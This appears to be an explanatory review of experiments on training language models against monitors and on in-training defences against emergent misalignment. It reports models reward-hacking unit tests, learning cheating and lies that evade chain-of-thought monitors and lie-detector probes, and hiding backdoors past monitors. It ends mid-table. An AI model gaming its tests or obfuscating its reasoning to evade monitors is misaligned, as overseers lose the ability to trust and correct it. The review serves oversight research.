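Baker and colleagues began with a monitor that had no part in the reward. OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model at the time to add features to existing code so that all the unit tests passed. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code does what it should. The model found two ways to pass them without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. The researchers had GPT-4o, a model weaker at programming, read the model's work and flag cheating. A simple text search could find these two cheats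 afterwards, so the researchers could count how many GPT-4o had missed. GPT-4o caught 95 percent of them when it could read the chain of thought, and 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. For the harder of the two cheats, the figures were 93 and 40 percent.

For the training experiment, the researchers used a less capable model. It received a small codebase with some failing tests and was rewarded for making them all pass. The researchers told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the model's edited tests but failed the originals, which is an undercount because it misses other ways to cheat. The monitor now read only the chain of thought. With an ordinary reward, the model cheated more and more as training went on, and about halfway through, the monitor was catching almost all of the cheating.

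The researchers then required the model to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. A model trained this way solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the ordinary one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of cheating it caught) fell to nearly zero.

As Yudkowsky predicted, the training partly improved the model's behaviour and partly made its cheating harder to detect. A developer relying only on the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had almost stopped.

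Baker and colleagues also ran a small-scale test of MacDermott's advice to discard failures instead of training on them. They sampled up to 32 answers from each model, stopping when one passed the monitor. Early in training, the model trained on the monitor did better even in this comparison, producing more honest solutions than the ordinary model without cheating more. About a quarter of the way through, cheating solutions that passed the monitor became much more common for that model but stayed rare for the ordinary one. Discarding also had a drawback, because by the middle of training the ordinary model often produced no acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

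A developer who knew when the turn came could stop training just before it and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues could detect the turn because they had the original tests. They expect that developers will often lack such a check as tasks grow more complicated, so they recommend leaving the chain of thought out of training, even if this somewhat reduces performance.

### Training against two monitors at once

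The cheats in OpenAI's experiment were crude, and Baker and colleagues say the monitor missed them only because it never saw the model's actions. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (2025) describes an experiment that varied what its monitor could read.

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 programming-contest problems and told it to solve each one while hiding a backdoor in the code, meaning a flaw that takes effect only on certain inputs. The model got some reward for a valid solution, more if the solution contained a working backdoor, and the most if the monitor also didn't flag it. The three monitors were all built on the older Sonnet 3.5. One read the final code without its comments, another read both the reasoning and the code, and a combined monitor flagged a solution if either of the others did. Anthropic set each monitor's threshold so that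 it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest solutions. It trained one version of the model against each monitor and then scored every version with all three.

The two versions trained against a single monitor each learned to get more backdoors past its own monitor, but the one trained against the reasoning monitor couldn't get past the monitor that read only code. The version trained against both monitors made little progress, even when it was allowed to reason for up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments).

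This gives some support to Arike's rule that developers should hold back measures that don't fail together. The two basic monitors ran on the same model and differed mainly in what they read, and that difference was enough to keep one useful after training against the other. This suggests that developers should pay at least as much attention to what a held-out monitor reads as to which model runs it.

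The failure to beat both monitors is much weaker evidence. In a short run, the model may never find a rare success that a longer run would find and reinforce. Anthropic used several orders of magnitude less computing power than it takes to train a commercial model. It says its results are not significant evidence against the industry's practice of keeping reasoning monitors out of training.

### Lie detectors and the conditions for honesty

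Both of those experiments used monitors that read text. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a probe instead. Cundy and Gleave, who work at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to know when training with a lie detector makes a model honest and when it makes the model's lies harder to detect.

The researchers built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks the AI system running the app whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background information directly contradicts it.

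The lie detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5 percent of the examples, with true labels, and used it to help label the rest. They imagine cheap raters who prefer a lie if they don't notice it, and expensive reviewers who check every answer the detector flags. A truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the labels favour the lie over the truth is

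$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which gives 73 percent for an undetected lie. (For a detected lie the formula gives 12 percent, although the paper says 5.) The detector affects training only through these labels, and no gradient passes through it.

Now take a model that lies without knowing which lies the detector will catch. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, the average value of a lie is

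$$-1 \cdot t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

The expected reward for lying is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies ($t > 1/3$). A detector that catches half of all lies should therefore be good enough, as long as the model can't learn which lies it catches.

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. Models trained this way lied 8 percent of the time when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, and 93 percent of the time when it caught 57 percent. The change came abruptly at a detection rate of roughly 70 percent, about twice the threshold for a model that lies blindly. Below that rate, the models had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

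The simple calculation also shows that an accurate detector doesn't remove the incentive. An undetected lie is still worth 2 when the detector catches 95 percent of lies, but there are few examples of such lies to learn from. GRPO takes its scores from a reward model, a second network trained on the labels. One variant used a stronger reward model, which recognised about 55 percent of undetected lies when the detector caught 70 percent of all lies, and about 35 percent when the detector caught 88 percent. Over the same range, the rate of lying fell from about 90 percent to 25 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's poorer recognition fully explains so large a fall.

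Catching more lies also meant flagging more truthful answers. The detector caught about 68 percent of lies when set to flag one truthful answer in a thousand, and 91 percent when set to flag one in a hundred. To catch more than 99 percent, it had to flag over a tenth of truthful answers. Because expensive reviewers check every flag, developers have a reason to accept a lower detection rate, even though lower rates are dangerous.

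Keeping the model close to its starting point helped too. Cundy and Gleave varied the penalty weight $\beta$ from the exponential formula in the previous section. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, around 90 percent of answers were undetected lies when $\beta$ was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, $\beta$ mattered much less.

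The training algorithm made a large difference. DPO learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model writes nothing during training, so it has much less opportunity to discover which lies evade the detector. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates, and 15 percent of the time with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies. Changing $\beta$ had no significant effect.

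These figures look less impressive given that the original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lied in 22 percent of cases on this dataset. A result just under 25 percent therefore means that DPO avoided making the model more deceptive, even though the labels often favoured lies. The clearest improvement came under GRPO with the most accurate detector, where the rate fell from 22 to 8 percent.

The results also depended heavily on human review. Suppose there are 120,000 answers, half of them lies, and the detector catches 80 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of truthful answers. Reviewers would check 48,600 flagged answers, on top of about 6,000 to train the detector. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that in this dataset, the same number of random checks would also have ensured that honesty earned more reward than lying. They expect the detector to have a clear advantage where lies are rarer.

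Cundy and Gleave also tried removing the reviewers and penalising every flagged answer automatically, which is closer to what a developer would do to save money. The results were similar to those with reviewers for detectors that caught up to 90 percent of lies. Above that, lying increased again, and one model trained with a 95 percent detector lied much more than the others. Catching that many lies meant penalising many truthful answers too, and they suspect that these false alarms gave the reward model information about the detector. A more sensitive detector may therefore be less safe to train on if nobody checks the answers it flags.

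### Goodfire's frozen copy

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. Goodfire's work on false claims keeps the same separation throughout reinforcement learning, so the trained model can raise its score only through the text it writes. Any trick that raises the score must be visible in that text, where a person or another monitor can look for it. The probe also puts no direct pressure on the trained model's own activations, so they remain available for an audit. The frozen copy of the original model is in effect a reward model that takes little compute and uses what the original network already represents. However, two models that write the same text get the same reward even if their internals differ, so this method can't do what Nanda hoped internals could help developers do, which is train a model to act well for the right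 reasons.

The probes seem to provide a good reward signal. Prasad and colleagues trained them to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that searched the web to check claims written by the untrained model. They put the computing cost of the rewards for the first 300 training steps at about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini judge every response. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded the model according to its own written verdicts, and it made more false claims than before. They never repeated that test under the final conditions, but the result suggests that the activations held information about accuracy that the model couldn't express in writing.

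Goodfire's main result, a 58 percent reduction in false claims, relies on running probes on the trained model as it writes. The probes interrupt the model when they detect a likely falsehood. The model then drafts 32 responses, and the reward probes help choose one to add to the text before the model continues. A false claim counts as removed if the model later corrects or withdraws it.

Only 10 points of the 58-percentage-point reduction come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 come from corrections and retractions, and the other 35 come from the model making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after seeing itself corrected. The untrained model, with the same monitoring probes and its own corrections inserted, achieves a reduction of about 31 percent. More than half of the full reduction is therefore possible without rewarding the model.

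Prasad and colleagues say that the probes still work on the trained model. Their results allow a comparison, with each figure averaged over three runs that recorded the model's responses without inserting them into the text.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| Caught by the monitoring probes | 10.9 | 9.6 |
| Missed by the monitoring probes | 6.6 | 6.2 |
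| Caught errors the model corrects or withdraws properly, one attempt | 17% | 52% |
| The same, with the reward probes helping to choose from 32 attempts | 31% | 55% |
| True claims, wrongly flagged, that the model stands by | 37% | 0% |

The monitoring probes, which find suspect claims, worked almost as well after training, catching 61 percent of false claims from the trained model's own activations, compared with 62 percent before. If training had merely hidden errors from these probes, they would have missed more false claims, but they missed slightly fewer. With responses inserted into the text, the share they caught fell from 62 to 56 percent, although the number they missed also fell. The reward never penalised the model for setting off these probes, so these results are weak evidence about what happens to a probe that a model has been trained to satisfy.

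The reward probes are the ones training could have spoiled. Prasad and colleagues used them to help choose among 32 attempts, applying them to either the frozen copy's activations or the trained model's, and the success rates barely differed. This shows that training didn't disturb how the network represents these responses, but the probes may now be worse at separating good responses from bad. Choosing with their help raised the success rate by 14 percentage points before training and by only 3 afterwards. The gain may have shrunk because the trained model writes good responses more consistently, which leaves less to choose between, or because it now writes more bad responses that the probes score highly. A direct test would measure how well the probes' rankings of the trained model's responses match Gemini's verdicts.

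The best evidence against obfuscation is the rise from 17 to 52 percent, because Gemini did the grading without using the probes. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so any consistent errors by Gemini would appear in both the grades and the probes. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

The last row shows a side effect. When a probe wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by the claim 37 percent of the time, and the trained model almost never did. This happened because the reward gave nothing for standing by a claim, and it doesn't involve evasion. Such false alarms are uncommon, at a little over one per answer of about 63 claims, and the 58 percent figure already includes the damage they do. Still, the training is meant to make the model more truthful, and here it taught the model to abandon true claims.

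All of these numbers come from a company reporting on its own method, which is close to what it sells. However, the company published results detailed enough to show the weaknesses above. Prasad and colleagues claim only that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and they write that further training might change that.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Model trained | What the monitor in training read | Origin of the misbehaviour | Check from outside the reward |
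|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | An OpenAI reasoning model below the frontier | Chain of thought | Arose in training, on tasks that made cheating easy | The original unit tests |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Code, reasoning, or both | Researchers instructed it | Monitors that the version hadn't trained against |
| Cundy and Gleave | Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | The original model's activations | Present at the start, and labels favoured undetected lies | GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time |
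| Prasad and colleagues | Gemma with 12 billion parameters | The frozen copy's activations | Present at the start | Gemini with web search, which had also labelled the probes' training data |

The experiments' designs suggest that the results differed because of what each monitor scored, not because training on probes works and training on text monitors fails. In Goodfire's experiment, the monitor scored the text that the researchers wanted to improve, so the model could do little to change a correction's score without changing the correction. In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor scored the chain of thought, but the harm was in the code, so the chain of thought could score well while the code was still harmful.

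A live model's activations are more like the chain of thought, because a penalty on them can change the reading without changing the output. If this explanation is right, Goodfire's success with a frozen copy is little evidence on whether developers could safely penalise the readings of a model's own activations. None of the four experiments tested that. Wehner and Fritz did, by putting a probe in the loss, but they used a model with 1 billion parameters and targeted toxicity, which anyone can check by reading the output.

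The result also depends on how hard it is for the model to behave honestly, as the reward table in the previous section showed. Goodfire's model could always withdraw a false claim it couldn't correct, and was rewarded for doing so, whereas OpenAI's model sometimes faced code it couldn't fix. Where training improved behaviour, it may have done so partly because the researchers chose a task on which behaving well was easy.

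### What remains unknown about frontier models

Frontier training gives a model far more opportunity than a short experiment does to find what a monitor misses. Goodfire trained for 360 steps. In OpenAI's experiment, the monitor seemed to have only benefits until about a quarter of the way through, so a short experiment with good results may have stopped before problems appeared.

Cundy and Gleave also found that lie detectors work better on larger models. Given one random lie and one random truthful answer, the detector gave the lie the higher score 98.1 percent of the time in a model with 1 billion parameters and 99.5 percent in one with 70 billion. But when they used a stronger reward model, the detector had to catch about 75 percent of lies to keep the trained model mostly honest, up from about 60 percent with the weaker one. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters and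 saw no clear trend with size. They also note that developers of reasoning models are using lower and lower values of $\beta$, which removes one of the protections that worked in their experiment.

Researchers could verify the misbehaviour in these experiments by rerunning a test, searching the web or comparing an answer with the background information. Yudkowsky and Nanda worry about a model with hidden goals that behaves well whenever it expects a check, and researchers have no comparable way to check for such goals. An experiment could plant a hidden goal and test whether training on a probe removes it, but none of these experiments did.

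Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function at frontier scale. This wasn't an experiment, and nobody can measure its effect without an otherwise identical model trained without the error. Redwood Research argues that the error makes current models harder to assess, because a misleading chain of thought could make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake. Redwood adds that later models could inherit some of the obfuscation if developers use these models' reasoning to start off their training.

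## Experiments that change what a model learns from its data

Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower dataset, can teach more than the developer intended. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Most of this behaviour disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Researchers often use emergent misalignment to test training methods that try to control what a model learns from its data. These methods change the model's activations or its updates during training, rather than rewarding the model for a low reading on a monitor.

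### Arithmetic in pirate speech

Goodfire's example, mentioned earlier, is a text that solves maths problems in the voice of a pirate. To see what the text would teach, the company splits the gradient using a sparse autoencoder, whose features each have a direction $d_j$ in activation space and an automatically generated English label. Each feature gets a score:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(t)\,\left(d_j \cdot g_t\right)$$

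Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $f_j(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token. A negative score means strengthening the feature would lower the loss, so training will tend to strengthen it. Goodfire found that training on the text would strengthen features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", as well as those for arithmetic and pirate speech.

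The company calls this method somewhat hacky. One reason is that the formula gives a score of zero to any feature that is inactive throughout the text, even if training is about to switch it on.

A developer who wants only the maths might delete the pirate component from the gradient and train on the rest. Goodfire says this fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. Suppose two directions in the activations make pirate words more likely, and a unit step raises their score by 3 along the first and by 1 along the second. An ordinary update moves in proportion to these effects, 3 units along the first and 1 along the second, so the score rises by $3 \times 3 + 1 \times 1 = 10$. If the developer deletes the stronger direction from the gradient, the score still rises by 1. The model still learns pirate speech, at a tenth of the speed, because the text it has to predict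 is still full of pirate words.

Goodfire says other algorithms can separate the two lessons, but it gives no measurements for this example. It also concedes that a developer could solve the toy problem by generating maths solutions without the pirate voice.

### When gradient descent has an easier option

Nanda hypothesizes that any intervention in training, whether it uses a probe or not, only has to be harder to break than a good alternative is to learn, because gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution.

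A model can fit insecure code either by becoming malicious in general or by learning only to write insecure code. Pirate text doesn't offer this choice, since a model can't predict pirate words without learning pirate speech. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that general misalignment is easier to learn because it requires smaller changes to the parameters. If the difference is modest, making the general solution slightly harder to learn may be enough to make the model learn the narrow one instead.

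Goodfire calls the underlying principle "not fighting backprop". A developer can follow it by making sure the data still allow a good solution, or by supplying the unwanted part of the lesson another way, so that the model's permanent parameters don't have to learn it.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) relies on the data permitting a good solution. Researchers find a direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept, then delete the activations' component along it throughout fine-tuning. Unlike deleting part of the gradient, this makes the model predict without the concept, so strengthening the concept along that direction doesn't lower the loss.

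*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares CAFT with methods that delete part of the gradient. All the figures below are for a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. A method succeeds in this test if the model learns to write insecure code, which is itself undesirable, but doesn't misbehave elsewhere. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

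| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Vulnerable code on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal component analysis | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction deleted from the gradient, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
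| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code 39.9 percent of the time. Measured from that baseline, the better version of CAFT, which takes its directions from the main patterns of variation in the activations, kept 83 percent of what ordinary fine-tuning taught and removed seven-eighths of the misalignment. Nanda, who helped develop CAFT, says only that his hypothesis "seems to somewhat work" there, which is a fair description of these results.

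Deleting a labelled direction from the gradient kept misalignment low for one epoch, but it had mostly returned after two, as Goodfire predicted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, also deletes a fixed part of the gradient, but misalignment stayed at zero for three epochs. They first fine-tune the model normally and record the strongest pattern in each layer's weight change. They then discard that model and train again from the start with those patterns blocked.

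GRASP may keep working because it blocks the route that training took but leaves many others by which the model can learn to write insecure code. This fits Nanda's hypothesis, but Goodfire predicted only that such deletion would fail eventually, and three epochs is a short test. GRASP also depends on the unwanted trait dominating the weight change, because if the task dominated instead, GRASP would stop the model from learning the task.

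CAFT did less well in two smaller tests by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, who used a variant with directions taken from GRASP. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on bad medical advice, the variant cut misaligned answers from 2.7 to 1.3 percent, and GRASP cut them to 0.5 percent. The other test used right-leaning financial discussions from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 12.3 under the CAFT variant and 6.1 under GRASP. The original model gave better financial advice than any of the fine-tuned versions, scoring 1.69 out of 5, compared with 0.99 for the model trained with GRASP and 0.77 for the ordinarily fine-tuned one.

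Nadaf tested a similar method on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the unwanted concept, Nadaf had the model read identical responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which Nadaf deleted from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The rate of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

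The model's score for the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give also fell, from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf measured this behaviour on the same alignment scale as the general misbehaviour, so any method that improved alignment everywhere would have lowered both scores. The result is weak support for Nanda's hypothesis, because the model may have failed to learn what it was being trained to do, rather than taking the narrow alternative.

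Deleting the same directions after fine-tuning instead of during it was much less effective, removing only about a third of the model's misalignment. Nadaf also reports a partial replication by Drake and Eberstadt, who used two other model sizes and a different fine-tuning method. They deleted a persona direction during training, and misalignment fell at both sizes.

When Nadaf deleted the same directions from the weight gradient instead, misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the deletion. Nadaf attributes this to the directions found in the activations having almost no overlap with the weight changes that produced the misalignment. GRASP takes its patterns from the weight changes themselves, which may be why it worked. But when Nadaf blocked directions taken from the weight changes of other misaligned models, judged misalignment fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent.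 Developers evidently can't determine which updates to block just from knowing which activations correspond to a trait.

### Adding the unwanted trait

Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT and adds the unwanted trait while the model trains. According to Kaczér and colleagues, who tested the method independently of its inventors, researchers first have a model answer questions under an "evil" instruction and under a helpful one. They then subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from the average for the "evil" answers. The result is a persona vector $e$, a kind of steering vector, which they multiply by a strength $\alpha$ and add to the activations during fine-tuning.

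*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. In a simplified case, if fitting the bad data requires the activations to move a distance $c$ along $e$, ordinary training makes the weights supply all of $c$. The added vector supplies $\alpha$, so the weights only have to supply $c - \alpha$, and this shift remains when the developer removes the vector after training. If $\alpha$ equals $c$, the weights don't shift at all, and a larger $\alpha$ pushes them away from the trait.

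By the same arithmetic, subtracting the vector during training should backfire, because the weights would then have to supply $c + \alpha$. Drake and Eberstadt tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model. Nadaf reports that misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, and real models are not this linear, but the result fits the idea that training compensates for whatever the developer adds or subtracts.

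Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers in four subjects. Preventative steering reduced general misalignment in the smaller model by an average of 96.6 percent, and they found a similar pattern in the larger one. The figures below are for the smaller model, and each comes from one run.

| Training data | General misalignment, ordinary | General misalignment, steered | Narrow misalignment, ordinary | Narrow misalignment, steered |
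|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

On code, the model learned the narrow lesson almost completely and showed almost no general misalignment. In the other three subjects, it also lost much of the narrow lesson, such as giving bad legal advice. This suggests that the method could also suppress a useful skill that is entangled with an unwanted trait. It did no such damage on the harmless tasks tested. Steered models learned arithmetic with redefined symbols about as well as ordinary ones did, and they answered 48.8 percent of Faroese reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 41.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

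The method failed in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths problems. Without steering, its accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent. With a weak persona vector it stayed at 66 percent, and with a stronger one it fell to 38 percent. This is probably because fine-tuning uses existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and a vector that makes those answers worse leaves few good ones to reward.

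Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where they used preventative steering against reward hacking in a model with 8 billion parameters. Steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The steered models solved 36 percent of a separate set of Python exercises, compared with 45 percent after reinforcement learning with no intervention and 60 percent for the model they started from. This is a serious limitation because frontier developers do much of their later training with reinforcement learning.

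Kaczér and colleagues also found that developers can get most of the benefit without intervening on the model's internals. They mixed 5 percent of ordinary, harmless examples into the training data, choosing ones to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. General misalignment fell by 94.3 percent, and the model still learned the narrow task in all four subjects, but it gave more incoherent answers than the steered model. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a developer worried about damaging its monitors.

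### Confining a lesson to parameters that developers can delete

With gradient routing, the model learns the unwanted lesson, but in a part of the network that developers can remove. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by masking the gradient on its way back through the network:

$$\tilde h = m \odot h + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(h)$$

The function $\text{stop}(h)$ has the same value as $h$ but passes no gradient. The model's forward computation is therefore unchanged, and only the activations for which the mask $m$ is 1 pass a gradient back. Developers choose a different mask for each kind of data. To remove a capability, they add some neurons, route the gradients from that capability's data to them during training, and delete them afterwards.

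Cloud and colleagues argue that when labels are incomplete, routing the unwanted data works better than leaving it out, because of an effect they call absorption. Once some examples have built features in the chosen region, the model also uses those features on similar unlabelled examples, so training is less likely to build them elsewhere. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single activation, and the words most closely associated with that activation came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

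In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 words connected with virology to a group of neurons. Deleting these neurons badly harmed the model's other abilities at first, raising the loss even more on general text than on virology text. The researchers repaired the model with a little training on general text, then retrained it on two virology documents to test whether the knowledge would quickly return. The loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

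In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used an improved version of this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 6 percent more computing power to learn the other subjects equally well. Restoring the deleted knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a standard method that removes knowledge after training. A model that had never seen articles on biology or neighbouring subjects also needed 92 million tokens to learn it. In a separate test, less of the unlabelled material leaked outside the chosen region as model size increased, but the largest model tested had only 64 million parameters.

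Ward and colleagues applied routing to reward hacking, using a monitor to decide which examples count as unwanted. They attached two sets of new parameters to a model, one to keep and one to delete. Both sets learn from each attempt unless the monitor flags it as cheating, in which case only the deletable set does. The reward never depends on the monitor, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the reward.

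They tested this on arithmetic puzzles that the model could also pass by cheating, with a monitor that detected only one kind of cheat. When they reduced the reward for cheating that the monitor detected, the model still cheated undetected on about 26 percent of puzzles. With routing, the full model cheated on up to 38 percent, but after they deleted the second set of parameters, the rate fell to 1.6 percent, below the starting rate of 4.7 percent. They report in the text that honest puzzle-solving improved by about 16 percentage points, though one of their tables implies 19.

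Routing probably worked here because training did not push the model towards other cheats. The kind that the monitor could detect still earned full reward, so the model learned that kind, and deleting the extra parameters removed it. Nanda's path of least resistance applies here too, but the easy option is a bad behaviour that developers plan to delete.

That explanation doesn't cover their experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, which learned from a fixed set of coding sessions and so couldn't choose its cheats. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When they later instructed the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent. Without that instruction, most of the methods had cheating rates below about 5 percent, so routing showed no clear advantage. The researchers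 also trained only one model per method. Ward and colleagues suggest that absorption may explain the result but call their evidence for it weak.

Routing can fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. It can also fail if useful skills end up in the parameters that developers delete. Ward and colleagues guarded against this by training the reduced model separately on tasks that offered no way to cheat. Without this training, performance fell to near zero in two of six toy experiments. In a version of the puzzles where only half allowed cheating, a simpler method, telling the model to misbehave during training and dropping the instruction afterwards, did just as well as routing.

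### Whether the tools still work afterwards

Most of these studies measure success by the model's behaviour. For a developer who also wants to use interpretability in audits, it matters just as much whether a probe can still detect the unwanted trait if some of it remains after training.

The clearest warning comes from an experiment by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues. They deleted a labelled direction from the gradient, but misalignment returned in the second epoch. They attribute this to the model finding new directions in which to encode the unwanted persona. If they are right, a probe fixed on the old direction would have missed at least some of the trait, even though nobody had trained the model to lower a probe's score. A new probe might still have found it.

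Preventative steering could cause a milder version of the problem. In the simplified case above, a large enough $\alpha$ leaves the weights shifted away from the persona vector. An auditor who still monitored the model with that vector, using an alarm threshold set on the original model, might then get a reassuring reading partly because training had moved the baseline. Auditors could check for this by recalibrating on examples of known misbehaviour.

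*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models using persona vectors, leaves it to future research whether its map of traits survives fine-tuning. It also reports a case where the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction for a trait, but a vector from a related fine-tuned model could be used instead. So failing to find a direction for a trait is not good evidence that the model lacks the trait.

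Nadaf edited a model's weights after training to remove the persona directions, then repeated an extraction on the edited model. About 97 percent of what the extraction found lay within the directions that the edit was supposed to have removed. The tool still worked, but the edit had not removed the persona, which returned at the same dose of an injected vector as before. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the tool would still work after a method that succeeds in removing a trait.

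The most direct check on gradient routing used a small image network. Cloud and colleagues routed the handwritten digits 0 to 4 to one half of the network's internal code and 5 to 9 to the other. They then trained a separate decoder on each half to reconstruct every digit, without letting this training affect the network. The decoder for the second half could reproduce only 5 to 9, which confirmed that the information was where the researchers had put it. This suggests that routing could make a network easier to inspect, though a result on digits may not carry over to deception.

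Routing also gives developers a model they can test their tools on, because the full model, before deletion, is known to cheat. Ward and colleagues found that their full model cheated on about 40 percent of a new set of programming problems, compared with 10 percent after deletion. A developer could check whether its existing probes detect the cheating in the full model, and whether probes fitted to the reduced model detect the cheating that remains. Developers could make the same comparison for CAFT and preventative steering on tasks where they can verify cheating independently.

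Nanda expects methods that use a model's internals in training to work best for steering it towards a narrow lesson or away from reward hacking. He also warns that using them against reward hacking might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general. Developers would miss that damage if they tested only the probe for the trait they set out to remove, so they should also test probes for other kinds of deception.

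## What frontier developers say they do

Outsiders know mostly what companies tell them about how commercial models are trained. These statements range from reports of how a company trained a particular model, to guidelines it hopes to follow, to rules it commits to. OpenAI has made all three kinds of statement about the chain of thought, and Anthropic has reported several mistakes.

### OpenAI's rule for graders

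In large-scale reinforcement learning, a second language model, called a grader, often reads a transcript of the model's attempt and scores it. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader removes the direct pressure under which OpenAI's coding model learned to evade its monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several companies, treats this unscored reasoning as an opportunity for safety because it may reveal an intention to misbehave.

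On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those the aviation and nuclear industries prepare. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

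OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices, so in September they were guidelines, not commitments. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that fully implementing them would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

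By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI also said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's own reviewers make these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them.

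### Reasoning that graders saw by mistake

A rule about graders works only if the company's software implements it. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, has collected Anthropic's reports of failures. It also examined OpenAI's case in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

| Model | Share of training in which the chain of thought could affect the reward | What went wrong |
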